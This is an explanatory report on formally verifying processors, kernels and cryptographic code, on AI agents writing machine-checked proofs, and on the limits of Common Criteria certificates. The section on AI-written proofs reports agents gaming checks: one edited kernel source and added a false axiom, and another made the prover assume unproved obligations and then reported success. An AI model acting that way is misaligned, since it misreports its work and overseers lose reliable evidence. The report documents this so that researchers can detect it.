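The processor is also about as simple as a modern one can be, with a three-stage pipeline, no cache and no branch predictor. Even so, the work took about three years, according to *Formal Verification for Processor Cores*, a slide deck by one of the people involved. Repeating the proof of the roughly 900 properties now takes under 45 minutes on a good machine with open-source tools, according to *open source correctness proof for ibex* by lowRISC, the organisation that maintains Ibex. The proof runs as part of Ibex's automatic tests, so the developers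 find out quickly when a change breaks it. One of lowRISC's caveats is that the proof applies to a specific configuration of Ibex, so a chip maker who switches on other options can't simply adopt the result.

### OpenTitan: the parts around the processor

Ibex is the processor in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that serves as a root of trust, the component a device's other security checks depend on. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that Nuvoton makes the first version, which is now in Chromebooks. *TitanCFI* (2024) lists the chip's other parts, including private memory, embedded flash and accelerators for encryption, hashing and signatures. The proof of Ibex doesn't cover these parts or the connections between them.

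In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search the top level of OpenTitan's circuit description, which connects the blocks and includes the flash controller and the alert handler. They found five previously unknown security-relevant bugs in 100 files with 23,500 lines. They reproduced all five in simulation, and OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed them. A missing protective measure also counted as a bug, and the search covered only one version of the source code, so the findings don't show that anyone can break into a Chromebook. But the circuit can't be changed after manufacture, so any such flaw that reaches production stays in every chip made from that version.

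### What one program can learn from a shared cache

The proof of CHERIoT-Ibex compares the processor's memory traffic with the specification and ignores how long each step takes. The instruction set doesn't define timing, so a processor can follow it exactly and still leak secrets through timing. VeriCHERI, a separate project, checked the same processor directly for leaks and found that an attacker could in principle use timing to learn a little about any word in memory. Ploix and colleagues acknowledge that their proof method could not have found this.

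The simplest case involves a cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a kernel runs a spy program and a program that handles a secret, and gives each its own memory.

1. The spy reads some of its own data, which now fills part of the cache.
2. The kernel pauses the spy and runs the other program. If that program reads memory that uses the same part of the cache, its data pushes out the spy's.
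3. The spy runs again and times how long its own data takes to load. A slow read means that the other program used that part of the cache.

If the other program's choice of address depends on an encryption key, that choice reveals something about the key to the spy program. The spy program never reads memory that isn't its own, so it doesn't break the kernel's access rules.

The seL4 team's answer is "time protection", which Qian Ge and others developed in 2018 and 2019 and which Sison describes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. The kernel must deal with every piece of processor state that programs share. It can divide the state between programs, or it can reset the state whenever it switches programs and then wait until a fixed time, so that programs can't learn anything from how long the reset took.

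Large caches outside the processor core are fairly easy to divide. The physical address of data determines where it can go in the cache, so a kernel can give each program addresses that map to its own region. The small caches inside the core, the branch predictor, and the table of address translations can't be divided this way, so the kernel has to clear them.

Common processors do not let the kernel clear all of these elements. On the x86 and Arm machines that Ge tested, many had no instruction to clear them, and some could not be switched off. The x86 machine could clear its innermost cache only by clearing all its caches, which is very slow. Some leaks were therefore impossible to close in software, however carefully the kernel was written or verified.

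The instruction set, which is the existing contract between hardware and software, specifies only the results of instructions. The seL4 team wants manufacturers to also guarantee that software can divide or clear all shared state and can wait until an exact time. With ETH Zürich, the team has a RISC-V prototype, Cheshire, that provides these guarantees. One new instruction clears everything in the core and waits until a set time, and the kernel can divide the outer cache into regions of different sizes and clear them one by one.

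The contract matters for proof as well as for performance. On older hardware, a kernel can sometimes imitate a clearing instruction by loading enough other data into a cache to push out what was there. Sison considers it infeasible to prove that this works without knowing the exact rule by which each cache discards data, and manufacturers are unlikely to disclose that rule.

A kernel must be able to clear individual regions of the cache when programs share data. Suppose it imitates a data diode, which lets data flow only one way, between two programs that share a page of memory. When the receiver reads the page, it changes what is in the cache, and the sender can detect the change by timing memory accesses. Information leaks back to the sender unless the kernel can clear exactly the affected region.

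Nobody has yet completed the proof that seL4 provides time protection, even on the prototype. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, reported in June that the team had defined the property and was still proving it for the kernel's abstract specification. The proof for the C code comes after that. The team originally planned to record every address the kernel touches, but this left more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, so they switched to a rule about where the kernel's references may point.

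### Power, faults and the factory

Timing can be counted in clock ticks, but power consumption and radiation are harder to represent in the chip's logic, where a wire holds only 0 or 1. In a real chip, a wire that changes value draws slightly more current than one that does not, and an attacker who measures the current thousands of times can work out a key.

The main defence is masking, which has nothing to do with the factory's masks. The chip splits each secret bit *b* into two shares, *b*₁ and *b*₂, where *b*₁ is random and *b* = *b*₁ ⊕ *b*₂. (The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1.) Either share alone is pure noise. The difficulty is to calculate without ever bringing the shares together. To multiply two secret bits *a* and *b*, a circuit needs four products:

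*ab* = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₂

If the circuit starts by combining the first two products, the intermediate result is *a*₁*b*, which depends on the whole secret *b*. Designers avoid this by mixing in a fresh random bit and fixing the order of the steps. If a synthesis tool reorders the steps to save space, the circuit gives the same results but loses its protection, and it will still pass an equivalence check.

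Tools such as SILVER, PROLEAD and CocoAlma look for this kind of error. *aLEAKator* (2025), which presents a newer method for masked hardware and software, cites all three. The tools typically assume an attacker who can observe a limited number of wires, and check that what the attacker sees is statistically independent of the secret. The resulting proof applies to this simplified attacker, but on the chip, neighbouring wires influence one another and signals arrive at slightly different times, so shares can mix in ways that a simple model leaves out.

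An attacker can also cause errors, for example with a dip in voltage or a laser pulse that flips a bit, but proofs about the logic assume that gates never fail. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), the usual defence is to repeat a calculation and compare the results, which reduces performance, as masking does. OpenTitan's boot software also stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so an attacker would have to flip eight particular bits to turn one into the other. It rechecks some values immediately after a comparison has matched them, which is redundant in a model where nothing fails. A verifier can add "any one bit may flip" to the model and prove that the chip detects the error, but the proof does not cover an attacker who flips two.

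Laboratories therefore still have to attack the finished chip. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes tests of engineering samples and production versions of OpenTitan chips against strong attackers. Fraunhofer worked with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, so the evaluation was less independent than its title suggests. It led to several hardening measures, some for future versions of the chip.

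Formally verifying a design doesn't help if the factory builds something else. A dishonest manufacturer could add a few gates, or weaken the source of random numbers that masking relies on, without invalidating any proof about the design. Ordinary tests are designed to find manufacturing defects and would probably miss a circuit that reacts only to a secret trigger. If the designer shares the layout, a buyer can strip some chips layer by layer and compare photographs with it. But this destroys the samples, doesn't prove that the remaining chips match the layout, and may miss changes that don't alter the visible shapes.

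### How far this is from an AI accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. The logic in Hickey's design has 100,000 to 200,000, assuming ten to twenty per cell, so Blackwell is about a million times larger. Verifying Blackwell would be less than a million times harder, because much of an accelerator is memory or copies of the same arithmetic unit, and one proof covers all the copies.

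Large chips are hard to verify because so many things happen in them at once. When engineers at Arm checked their much more complex processors against the instruction set, they obtained only bounded proofs, which cover a limited number of clock cycles. They also left out exceptions and the unit that controls access to memory. The checks were still valuable for finding bugs.

Going by these cases, the prospects differ a lot between the blocks of an accelerator:

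- **Arithmetic units** are good candidates. Rockwell Collins' *Evaluatable High Assurance Microprocessors* (2002) already lists floating-point operations in AMD's K5 and Athlon processors among the applications of ACL2. AI chips also use short number formats, and a multiplier for two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all.
- **Small control processors and the root of trust** are close to Ibex in scale. Engineers could prove the processor core, while the memory, cryptography and wiring around it would need separate proofs.
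- **Memory protection** may allow a proof of one rule, for example that no request from one customer's program reaches another customer's data. A full proof would be much harder because many requests are in progress at the same time.
- **The network between units and the memory controllers** suit proofs about individual protocols and bounded searches for bugs.
- **The whole chip** is out of reach for now. Besides its size, it lacks a complete public specification to prove it against.

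As with a verified kernel, a chip's security also depends on the parts around the verified block. An accelerator with a verified root of trust could still leak a customer's data through a shared cache or an error in the wiring between two units.

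## How much cheaper do AI-written proofs make high assurance?

Two projects from 2026 suggest that AI agents can cut the human time needed for machine-checked proofs by a factor of roughly 10 to 40. The cost of a top-level evaluation falls much less, because the vendor still pays for attack testing, site visits and reviews, and people still have to decide what to prove.

### A Unix-like kernel in 102 days

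*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, MIT, 2026) describes the largest result, a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching. At 6,657 lines of C and assembly, xv6 is somewhat smaller than seL4, but it does more inside the kernel, with a file system, pipes and a disk driver, and it runs on eight processor cores at once. AI agents wrote the proofs using Anthropic's Claude Code, and the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq) checked them.

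The seL4 proofs rely on assumptions about caches, address translation and DMA devices. Kaashoek and Zeldovich instead modelled most of this hardware. They started from the official formal model of the RISC-V instruction set, written in Sail, which describes how a core fetches and executes instructions and looks up addresses in the page tables that map a program's memory. They added shared memory, a disk controller that uses DMA, serial ports, an interrupt controller and power failures. The model's parts run concurrently. The proof is about the compiled kernel, so it covers the boot and assembly code and doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

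The method is concurrent separation logic, which divides the machine's state into pieces with owners. A proof about one kernel function can use only the registers, memory and device state that the function owns. Data that several cores share typically belongs to a lock. A function owns the data while it holds the lock, and must leave the data in a valid state when it releases the lock. Agents could therefore prove different functions in parallel.

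The ownership rule also exposes bugs. When a process ends, one kernel function clears the field that records its parent. The function held a lock, but not the one that protects this field, so the proof could not be completed. The project found ten bugs in the kernel, one in xv6's search program, one in the Sail model and one in a tool that translates the model. One of the kernel bugs let a new program run old instructions that an earlier program had left in the processor's instruction cache. Tests on the usual emulator could not have found this bug, because the emulator doesn't reproduce that cache.

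| Measure | xv6 project |
|---|---|
| Kernel | 6,657 lines of code, compiled to 8,725 instructions |
| Proof text written by agents | 1.27 million lines |
| Elapsed time | 102 days |
| Instructions from the two researchers | 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words |
| Agents' running time | 2,153 hours |
| Running cost | Under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented cloud computers |

If both researchers worked on the project every day, they spent 204 person-days on it, or a little under one person-year at 220 working days a year. seL4's correctness proof and tools took 20.5 person-years, and a repeat was estimated to take eight, so a rough comparison suggests the agents cut human effort by a factor of 9 to 22.

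The comparison overstates AI's savings in some respects. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had verified a file system years earlier, and few companies could hire such experts. The $3,000 also reflects flat-rate subscriptions. The agents read 174 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and at even ten cents per million, those alone would have cost about $17,000. In other respects the comparison understates the savings, because the xv6 proof covers several cores, DMA and the boot code, which the seL4 proofs leave out.

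### What the agents could not do

The agents were good at proving a function correct once someone had written a clear specification for it, but poor at choosing the concepts in which to write specifications. For the file system, they described every function in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, which made the specifications so long that the agents could not finish the proofs. They finished them after the researchers made them introduce the concepts of a file and a directory. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers discarded its work and started again with a more precise request. In three cases they did this more than once.

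Some shortcuts would have undermined the result. When an agent could not prove that the function that allocates a new file record was correct, it once changed the kernel's source code to make the proof easier. On another attempt it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The axiom was false because of a real bug in the kernel that the agent had not noticed. The researchers caught it because an automatic report lists every axiom the main theorem depends on.

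Near the end, the researchers discovered a flaw in their theorem that the file system survives a crash. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot, so it proved nothing about crashes. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and learned of the assumption only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

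### What the xv6 theorem covers

One of the main theorems describes what may appear on the console. If the user types a command that prints "hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Other results show that user programs can't corrupt the kernel's memory and that the file system stays consistent after a power failure.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove confidentiality, meaning that one process cannot learn another's data, although the seL4 team did. They also did not prove that the kernel keeps making progress, so a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy the console theorem.

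The remaining assumptions are mostly about the hardware model. Real RISC-V processors may reorder memory accesses in more ways than the model allows, and the proof doesn't cover a processor that does. To check the model, the researchers ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, but one showed that a disk can finish requests in a different order than the model assumed, so they had to change the model and part of the proof. Users must also trust Rocq's core, the translation of the Sail model into Rocq, and a Python script that copies the compiled kernel into the proof.

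### Cryptography with 49,280 proof obligations

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on a project using AI-written proofs at secunet, a German security company. AI agents wrote nearly all of the project's 77,700 lines of security software, and a person wrote 1,800. The software includes encryption and signature algorithms, some designed to resist quantum computers, and the protocols SSH, TLS and IKEv2, which protect remote logins, web traffic and virtual private networks.

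The agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. Its tool, GNATprove, generates proof obligations, which are small statements that must hold for the code to be correct. For example, an index must never go past the end of an array. Automatic solvers prove most of these obligations, so there is much less proof to write than in Rocq. When a solver fails, the agent adds information to the code or fixes it, then tries again. GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations.

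The claim about savings rests on little data. Three of the modules took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in AI fees in total. One of them, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and prove a comparable version. That cuts human time by a factor of 40, or about 20 after counting the time spent on review and on preparing instructions for the agents. Philipp calls this single comparison "illustrative only".

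Most of the proofs also establish fairly little. Only some parts, such as the SHA hash functions, AES encryption and one key-exchange algorithm, are proven to compute the right result. For all the post-quantum algorithms and protocols, the main guarantee is that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads of uninitialised memory, but code without these errors can still give wrong answers.

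### Defects that passed every proof

The two ends of an SSH connection must derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. In the SSH module, the agent swapped two of the values. The connection appeared to open normally, because the opening steps don't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, the most common implementation. GNATprove could not catch the mistake because nobody had stated the order as a property to prove.

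FrodoKEM had a similar fault. Its encoder packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the algorithm. The code never overflowed or read outside its memory, so every proof obligation about run-time errors held. The published test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

GNATprove also can't detect timing leaks, because it doesn't model how long code takes to run. Philipp used two separate testing tools and made the agents' work fail if the tools found a leak. Unlike a proof, testing can miss leaks that the tools don't trigger.

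The agents also cheated when the checks allowed it. In an early version of another algorithm, an agent could not prove some obligations, so it used a command that makes GNATprove assume they are true, and reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents excluded many pieces of code from proof. An automatic ban on exclusions would not work, because code that communicates over the network has to be excluded. A person has to review the exclusions instead.

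Benchmark designers now expect this behaviour. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether agents can write whole software projects and prove them correct, screens for declarations that make a proof trivial or make the program that runs differ from the one that was proved.

### Why the seL4 scores differ

Other researchers have tested AI on the existing seL4 proofs. They remove the human-written proof of a theorem, ask a model to write a new one, and run the result through the proof checker Isabelle. Two scores from 2026, 51.67% and 77.6%, come from quite different tests, so the difference between them is not good evidence of rapid progress.

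| | Zhang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Score | 51.67% | 77.6% |
| Theorems | 660 from parts that the seL4 project calls important | About 2,800, mostly chosen at random from nearly all of seL4 |
| Method | The model writes a whole proof in one pass | The system searches step by step, and Isabelle checks each step |
| Extra help | Relevant definitions and lemmas | Automatic provers that repair steps and finish proofs |

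Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, wanted a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. The best earlier score they cite is 27.06%, on another selection of seL4 theorems. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, also used small models but gave them far more computing time per theorem. Their system generates up to 128 possible next steps, runs them in Isabelle, and discards results that have a counterexample or repeat an earlier state. It then continues from the most promising of the remaining results.

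The share of theorems proved is a poor guide to labour saved, because many seL4 theorems are easy. Isabelle's standard automatic prover, Sledgehammer, solved 40.3% of the theorems in He and colleagues' test without any language model. Their own system solved theorems that account for only 36.2% of the lines of human proof, and it solved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. They estimate that it would save experts 79.8% of proof-writing effort, but that estimate weights all theorems equally, however long their proofs, so it mostly reflects the success rate.

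Both tests also leave out the hardest work. The model receives a theorem that people have already stated, in a library of lemmas they have arranged so that the theorem follows. The invariants, which took most of the original effort, are already in place. Newer seL4 tests don't make comparison easier. *PROMISE* (2026) uses a third selection, of 223 theorems, and counts a proof only if the whole surrounding theory still builds.

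Results from later in 2026 are higher, but come from Rocq projects rather than seL4. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent proved 90.3% of a sample from one collection of Rocq theorems and 95.8% of a sample from another. The agent searches the project for useful lemmas and rewrites whole proofs after reading Rocq's errors. General coding agents did about as well but cost more. The agent also stayed above 90% on a project published after the language model's release, so memorised proofs don't explain the score. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) also found that a coding agent with no special training in proof could outperform specialised systems.

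Whole programs are a better test of agents than isolated theorems, and xv6 is not the only example. According to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, agents wrote a verified garbage collector (the part of a language's runtime that frees unused memory) for OCaml. It has more than 100,000 lines of proof and can replace the existing collector in one release of OCaml. The scores on seL4 theorems therefore probably understate what current agents can do with seL4's proofs.

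### Which costs fall

A vendor who wants EAL6 or EAL7 pays for much more than proofs, which supply only part of the design evidence.

| Part of the cost | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|
| Writing proofs | Large reduction, perhaps tenfold or more |
| Updating proofs after a change | Large reduction |
| Writing design documents and tests | Probably some reduction, since agents can draft both |
| Choosing and reviewing the specification | Little reduction; people still find serious mistakes here |
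| Searching code and circuit designs for flaws | Some reduction, as the agents that examined OpenTitan showed |
| Attacking a physical chip | No clear reduction |
| Auditing development and production sites | No clear reduction |
| Review by the certification body | No clear reduction, and more proofs could mean more to review |

The work AI saves on updates may matter more than the work it saves on the first proof. Recompiling xv6 moves instructions and addresses around, which breaks proofs throughout the project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved to a new version of the kernel 26 times, and in the median case an agent needed 35 minutes and two prompts to repair all the proofs. The worst case took about 12 hours. The seL4 team's redesign of message replies took about a person-year, though it was a different change. A vendor who can repair a proof overnight has less reason to leave a certified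 product untouched, but the laboratory and the certifier would still need to look at the new version.

If proofs make up a share *p* of the total cost and AI makes them *k* times cheaper, the new total is 1 − *p* + *p*/*k* of the old one. At the old rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, a 10,000-line kernel would cost $10 million. At the seL4 project's rates, a correctness proof and its tools would cost about $3.3 million, so *p* is about 0.33. If AI makes that work 20 times cheaper, the total falls to about $6.9 million, and even free proofs would only reduce it to about $6.7 million.

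The result depends heavily on *p*, the proofs' share of the cost, which is uncertain. The two prices also come from different projects and years. If proofs made up 80% of the cost, the same twentyfold saving on them would cut the total to $2.4 million. But a vendor who does only what EAL6 and EAL7 require writes less proof than the seL4 team did, and so saves less. For a data diode with one rule and no software, the proof was probably never the main expense.

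Vendors may instead use cheaper proofs to get more assurance for the same money, for example by extending the proofs from the design to the code. This would close a gap in EAL7, but the certificate would not show it because EAL7 is the highest level.

### Will certifiers accept these proofs?

It is unclear whether any certification body has accepted an AI-written proof in an evaluation. The most relevant published rules are in *Requirements on the Use of Coq* (2021), by ANSSI and the French computer science institute Inria, which covers how vendors should use the Coq proof checker in Common Criteria evaluations. The rules address which version of Coq to use, rechecking finished proofs with a separate program, restrictions on certain features, and the use of axioms. According to the abstract of *The use of Coq for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2020), a talk about the project, the aim was to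 make such proofs "easier to read and evaluate".

Klein's argument that an evaluator can skip the proof itself also holds when an AI wrote the proof. For the xv6 console theorem, the definitions come to 4,627 lines plus about 21,000 lines of the Sail model, which is a small fraction of the length of the proof. An evaluator could read the 4,627 lines in a few weeks and rely on wider public scrutiny for the Sail model.

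However, AI-written proofs are less useful to an evaluator who wants to understand why a product is secure. Human authors usually organise a proof so that colleagues can follow it, but nobody will read 1.27 million lines to learn why a product is secure. Certifiers would have to accept that they understand the claim and its assumptions but not the argument, and they would need to check for hidden axioms and empty theorems of the kind the agents produced. Those checks take skilled people, and certification bodies may not have enough of them.

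Outside Common Criteria, regulators are starting to give proofs some credit. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products. According to the seL4 Foundation, the drafters of the Act's standard for operating systems, which is not yet final, have accepted three additions that recognise formal verification as a way to establish correctness, integrity and confidentiality. Without these additions, the maker of a verified kernel would also have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors.

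The organisers of a panel at the 2026 seL4 Summit described a wider deadlock, in which authorities won't require formal verification until the tools and the supply of specialists are mature, and companies won't invest in either until there is a market. AI reduces the need for specialists who write proofs, so it removes part of the authorities' objection. Authorities would still need people who can judge whether the property proved is the one a buyer needs.

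## Is the product in use the one that was certified?

A Common Criteria certificate holds only for the evaluated configuration, and few installations keep that configuration for long. Their owners add software, change settings and install security updates, usually for good reasons, and the evidence behind the certificate then applies only in part.

French certifiers have stated this limit since at least *Rapport de certification 2002/06* (2002), published by DCSSI, ANSSI's predecessor. In a more recent report, ANSSI (2025) makes users responsible for recreating the conditions of the evaluation.

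### How installations leave the evaluated configuration

| What changes | Example | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A phone maker runs Huawei's HongMeng kernel on a new processor | The kernel on the Kirin 9000 |
| Settings | An administrator switches on a feature that the manual says to leave off | The product with the feature off |
| Patches | A customer updates the L4Re separation kernel from version 1.0.1 to 1.0.2 | Version 1.0.1, in the German certificate of 2025 |
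| Added software | A company installs a driver that runs inside a certified operating system | The system without that driver |
| Surroundings | An untrained technician installs an Arbit data diode | A diode that a trained person has installed |

Some of these changes matter much more than others. An operating system is built to contain ordinary programs, so a new text editor probably doesn't invalidate the laboratory's findings. A driver that runs inside the kernel can bypass every check the laboratory tested. Extra memory is usually harmless, but a different processor may have caches that the kernel can't clear. The certificate covers only the exact configuration that was evaluated, so the owner has to judge each change alone. Users of seL4 have the same problem with its proofs, which hold only for certain processors and settings.

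Often the evaluated configuration was never close to what customers need. Microsoft's *The Importance of the “Evaluated Configuration” in Common Criteria Evaluations*, a blog post by a former evaluator, explains why with an imaginary operating system. Its maker wants a certificate as cheaply as possible, so it submits only the kernel and a minimum of drivers and utilities, without graphics or complicated network protocols. It can then advertise the certificate for the whole product. If its rivals do the same, customers can't use certificates to tell the products apart, and no vendor has a reason to evaluate more. The former evaluator recalls that every vendor asked at some point for the minimum changes needed to pass.

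The post recommends that vendors compete by evaluating more useful configurations that include a web server and a database. Microsoft had an interest in that advice, since the post cites its Linux competitors Red Hat and SUSE as examples of vendors with small evaluated configurations, but the incentive the post describes is real.

### A SUSE Linux computer

SUSE sells a version of Linux for businesses and explains its evaluations in its *Security and Hardening Guide*. The laboratory inspects one specific configuration, and the evaluation documents include a separate Administrator's Guide that explains how customers can reproduce it. The table compares that configuration with a typical company computer.

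| | Evaluated configuration | Typical installation |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Follows the evaluation's Administrator's Guide | Uses the installer's defaults or the company's own template |
| Privileged programs | The administrator removes setuid bits | Programs keep the setuid bits they came with |
| Procedures afterwards | The guide prescribes them | The company decides |
| Software | The reference system | Whatever the computer's job requires |
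| Updates | The evaluated version | Fixes as SUSE releases them |

A setuid bit makes a program run with the rights of its owner, often the administrator, no matter who starts it. A bug in such a program can give an ordinary user full control. Removing the bit reduces this danger but can also stop users from doing things they are used to doing.

Extra software builds up easily. In SUSE's example, a customer selects one add-on for the Apache web server, and the installer also selects every package that Apache needs. If the customer then applies a month of updates, little of the original reference system may be left.

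The evaluated configuration isn't necessarily the safest one. SUSE warns customers not to mistake it for a hardened configuration, and in the same guide recommends running each service on its own server and confining services with AppArmor, a tool that restricts what a program can do. An administrator who follows this advice could make a computer safer but less like the certified one.

The assumptions about people and hardware are just as easy to break. The certificate for Oracle Linux, a similar product, rests on the shared protection profile for operating systems. Its record in the sec-certs database lists the assumptions that the underlying computer is trustworthy, users are neither careless nor hostile, and administrators are competent and honest. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind that database, cites an older example from Jonathan Shapiro, the critic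 of the lower levels. He examined a version of Windows certified at EAL4 and found that the evaluation assumed a non-hostile and well-managed community of users, which a computer that accepts connections from the whole internet does not have.

### The patch dilemma

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in a certified product, and the vendor releases a fix a week later. Customers can then either install a version that no laboratory has evaluated or keep the certified version, with a flaw that attackers can read about.

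The vendor has a similar choice. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier ask whether a vendor should issue the fix and technically lose the certification, or keep the certification by continuing to sell the vulnerable version. The EUCC makes the choice explicit by requiring certified products to be strictly identical to the evaluated one.

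Installing the fix is the better choice for almost every customer. A typical fix changes a small part of the product, so most of the evaluation's findings probably still hold, while the published flaw is definitely a weakness. The choice is harder for an organisation that must use a certified version, such as a defence agency. Someone there has to approve an exception, and the computers may stay unpatched until then.

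### Remedies and how long they take

Common Criteria has several ways to bring a changed product back under a certificate:

- **Maintenance.** The vendor writes an impact analysis that describes the change. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it publishes a short maintenance report, and the vendor avoids a full evaluation.
- **Re-certification.** For a major change, a laboratory evaluates the new version and reuses what it can from the previous evaluation. The certification body then issues a new certificate.
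- **Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR).** At the strictest grade of this family, ALC_FLR.3, the vendor must send fixes automatically to registered customers.
- **Evaluated patch procedures.** Under the EUCC, a vendor can have its method of producing and installing patches evaluated together with the product.

Flaw remediation makes customers more likely to receive a fix, but it doesn't certify the fixed version. For example, the certificate for L4Re 1.0.1 (BSI, 2025) includes the flaw remediation component ALC_FLR.3, but the company behind L4Re obtained a new certificate for version 1.0.2, BSI's *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-04-0003* (2026). The first certificate runs until 17 February 2030 and the second until 15 April 2031. If both last five years, BSI issued them about 14 months apart.

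Smart-card chips are recertified more often. ANSSI's *Catalogue produits, services, profils de protection, sites certifiés, qualifiés, agréés* (2026) lists four EAL6+ certificates for Samsung's S3NSEN6 chip, dated November 2022, September 2023, November 2024 and December 2025. The first three are for versions 0, 1 and 2, and the last is for version 2 again. Another Samsung chip, the S3B512C, received four certificates for the same version between July 2022 and December 2024. The repeat certificates for unchanged versions fit BSI's advice to have chips reassessed regularly. These dates don't show how long each evaluation took.

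The EUCC's patch rules aim to shorten the wait. Under the regulation as adopted in 2024, before its 2025 amendment, the treatment depends on what the patch changes:

1. If the patch affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the vendor reports it to the certification body and the certificate stays as it is.
2. If the patch makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews it and the certification body can issue an updated certificate.
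3. If the patch closes a critical vulnerability, the vendor can release it immediately while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

The vendor has five working days to report or submit the patch. Customers can now get a critical fix while the vendor remains in good standing, but for a while they still run code that the laboratory hasn't finished checking.

Maintenance reports have a mixed record of dealing with known vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues found and read 25 reports on products in which a vulnerability had been disclosed after certification but before the report. One report described a manual update meant to keep a vulnerable feature, off by default, turned off. The feature apparently remained in the product, so customers had to know not to use it. Another report, issued three years after certification, covered fixes for three vulnerabilities that were already public before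 the original certificate. Several reports included the argument that a flaw lay outside the target of evaluation, which customers can't check because the impact analysis is confidential.

### How many certificates are current?

Most vendors don't use maintenance. Kaluvuri and colleagues found that only 22% of certified products were under maintenance, or about 15% excluding smart cards. Their data are more than ten years old, and the 22% is approximate. Of the 1,876 certificates whose documents they could process, 344 were under maintenance, or about 18%.

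Kaluvuri and colleagues also compared databases certified at EAL4+. About 25% of the maintained ones had a publicly known vulnerability, against 85% of the others. This doesn't show that maintenance removes flaws, since the maintained products may have been newer, and the researchers did not check whether the flaws affected the evaluated configuration.

Certificates also expire. Under a rule in force since 1 June 2019, a certificate stays on the international list of Common Criteria for five years and then moves to an archive, unless the certifier has extended it. National practice has varied. Of three certificates that sec-certs lists as issued within two days of each other in June 2019, one for Apple's Safari browser in the United States lasted two years, one for a Turkish smart-card system lasted three, and one for a German smart-card system lasted five. By the time of Janovsky and colleagues'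 study, the list had 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones, so about 70% were archived.

An archived certificate doesn't mean that the product has become insecure. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, and only two of those products had a publicly recorded vulnerability, so vendors probably ended most of the certificates for other reasons. But attackers have had years to improve since the laboratory's tests. The chip-security scheme PSA Certified puts no expiry dates on its certificates, but it warns that confidence in a certificate diminishes with time and recommends that holders consider renewal every year.

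Expiry does have commercial consequences. According to Corsec's *Deconstructing Common Criteria*, an active listing often determines whether a product remains eligible for government purchase. Corsec sells certification services, so it benefits when vendors renew, but the Samsung renewals suggest that large manufacturers also value a current listing.

### ProvenCore and the supercomputer

A certificate can be used to advertise a product quite different from the one it describes, as with ProvenCore, a small operating system that France certified at EAL7 in 2019. Its maker, ProvenRun, advertises that the computer company Eviden chose the "CC EAL7 certified ProvenCore" for its BullSequana SH supercomputers, which run AI and scientific workloads.

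ProvenCore runs there on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's main board. Administrators use it to switch on the server, monitor it and update its firmware remotely, even when the main processors are off. An attacker who controls the controller can do serious damage, so Eviden had good reason to want strong protection.

| | What France certified | What ProvenRun advertises |
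|---|---|---|
| Version | ProvenCore 1.0 | ProvenCore, no version given |
| Hardware | An Arm-based platform, according to ProvenRun | Several generations of ASPEED management controllers |
| Date | 29 May 2019 | Platforms from 2024 to 2028 |
| Functions | An operating system | Also secure boot, signed updates and protection against rollback to old firmware |

#### Is the certificate still valid?

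The product in use is very probably not the one that was certified. ANSSI's certificate has no expiry date and dates from three days before the five-year rule took effect. But the rule applies to any certificate that is five years old, so this one was due to be archived on 29 May 2024 unless ANSSI extended it. ANSSI began to take validity dates into account in November 2020, according to the version history in its *Certification de produits* (2022).

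ProvenRun's own list of certifications shows no extension or renewal. ANSSI's February 2026 catalogue does not list the company among its current or archived Common Criteria products, but that absence proves little because the catalogue includes only suppliers who have agreed to appear in it.

#### Does it cover the supercomputer's hardware?

There is no sign that the certificate covers ASPEED's recent controllers. ProvenRun's announcement described the certified product as ProvenCore for Arm Cortex-A, a large family of processors. ASPEED's controllers use Cortex-A cores too, but that is not enough, because a kernel depends on details such as the memory controller and the boot process. A laboratory in 2019 also could not have tested hardware generations planned for as late as 2028.

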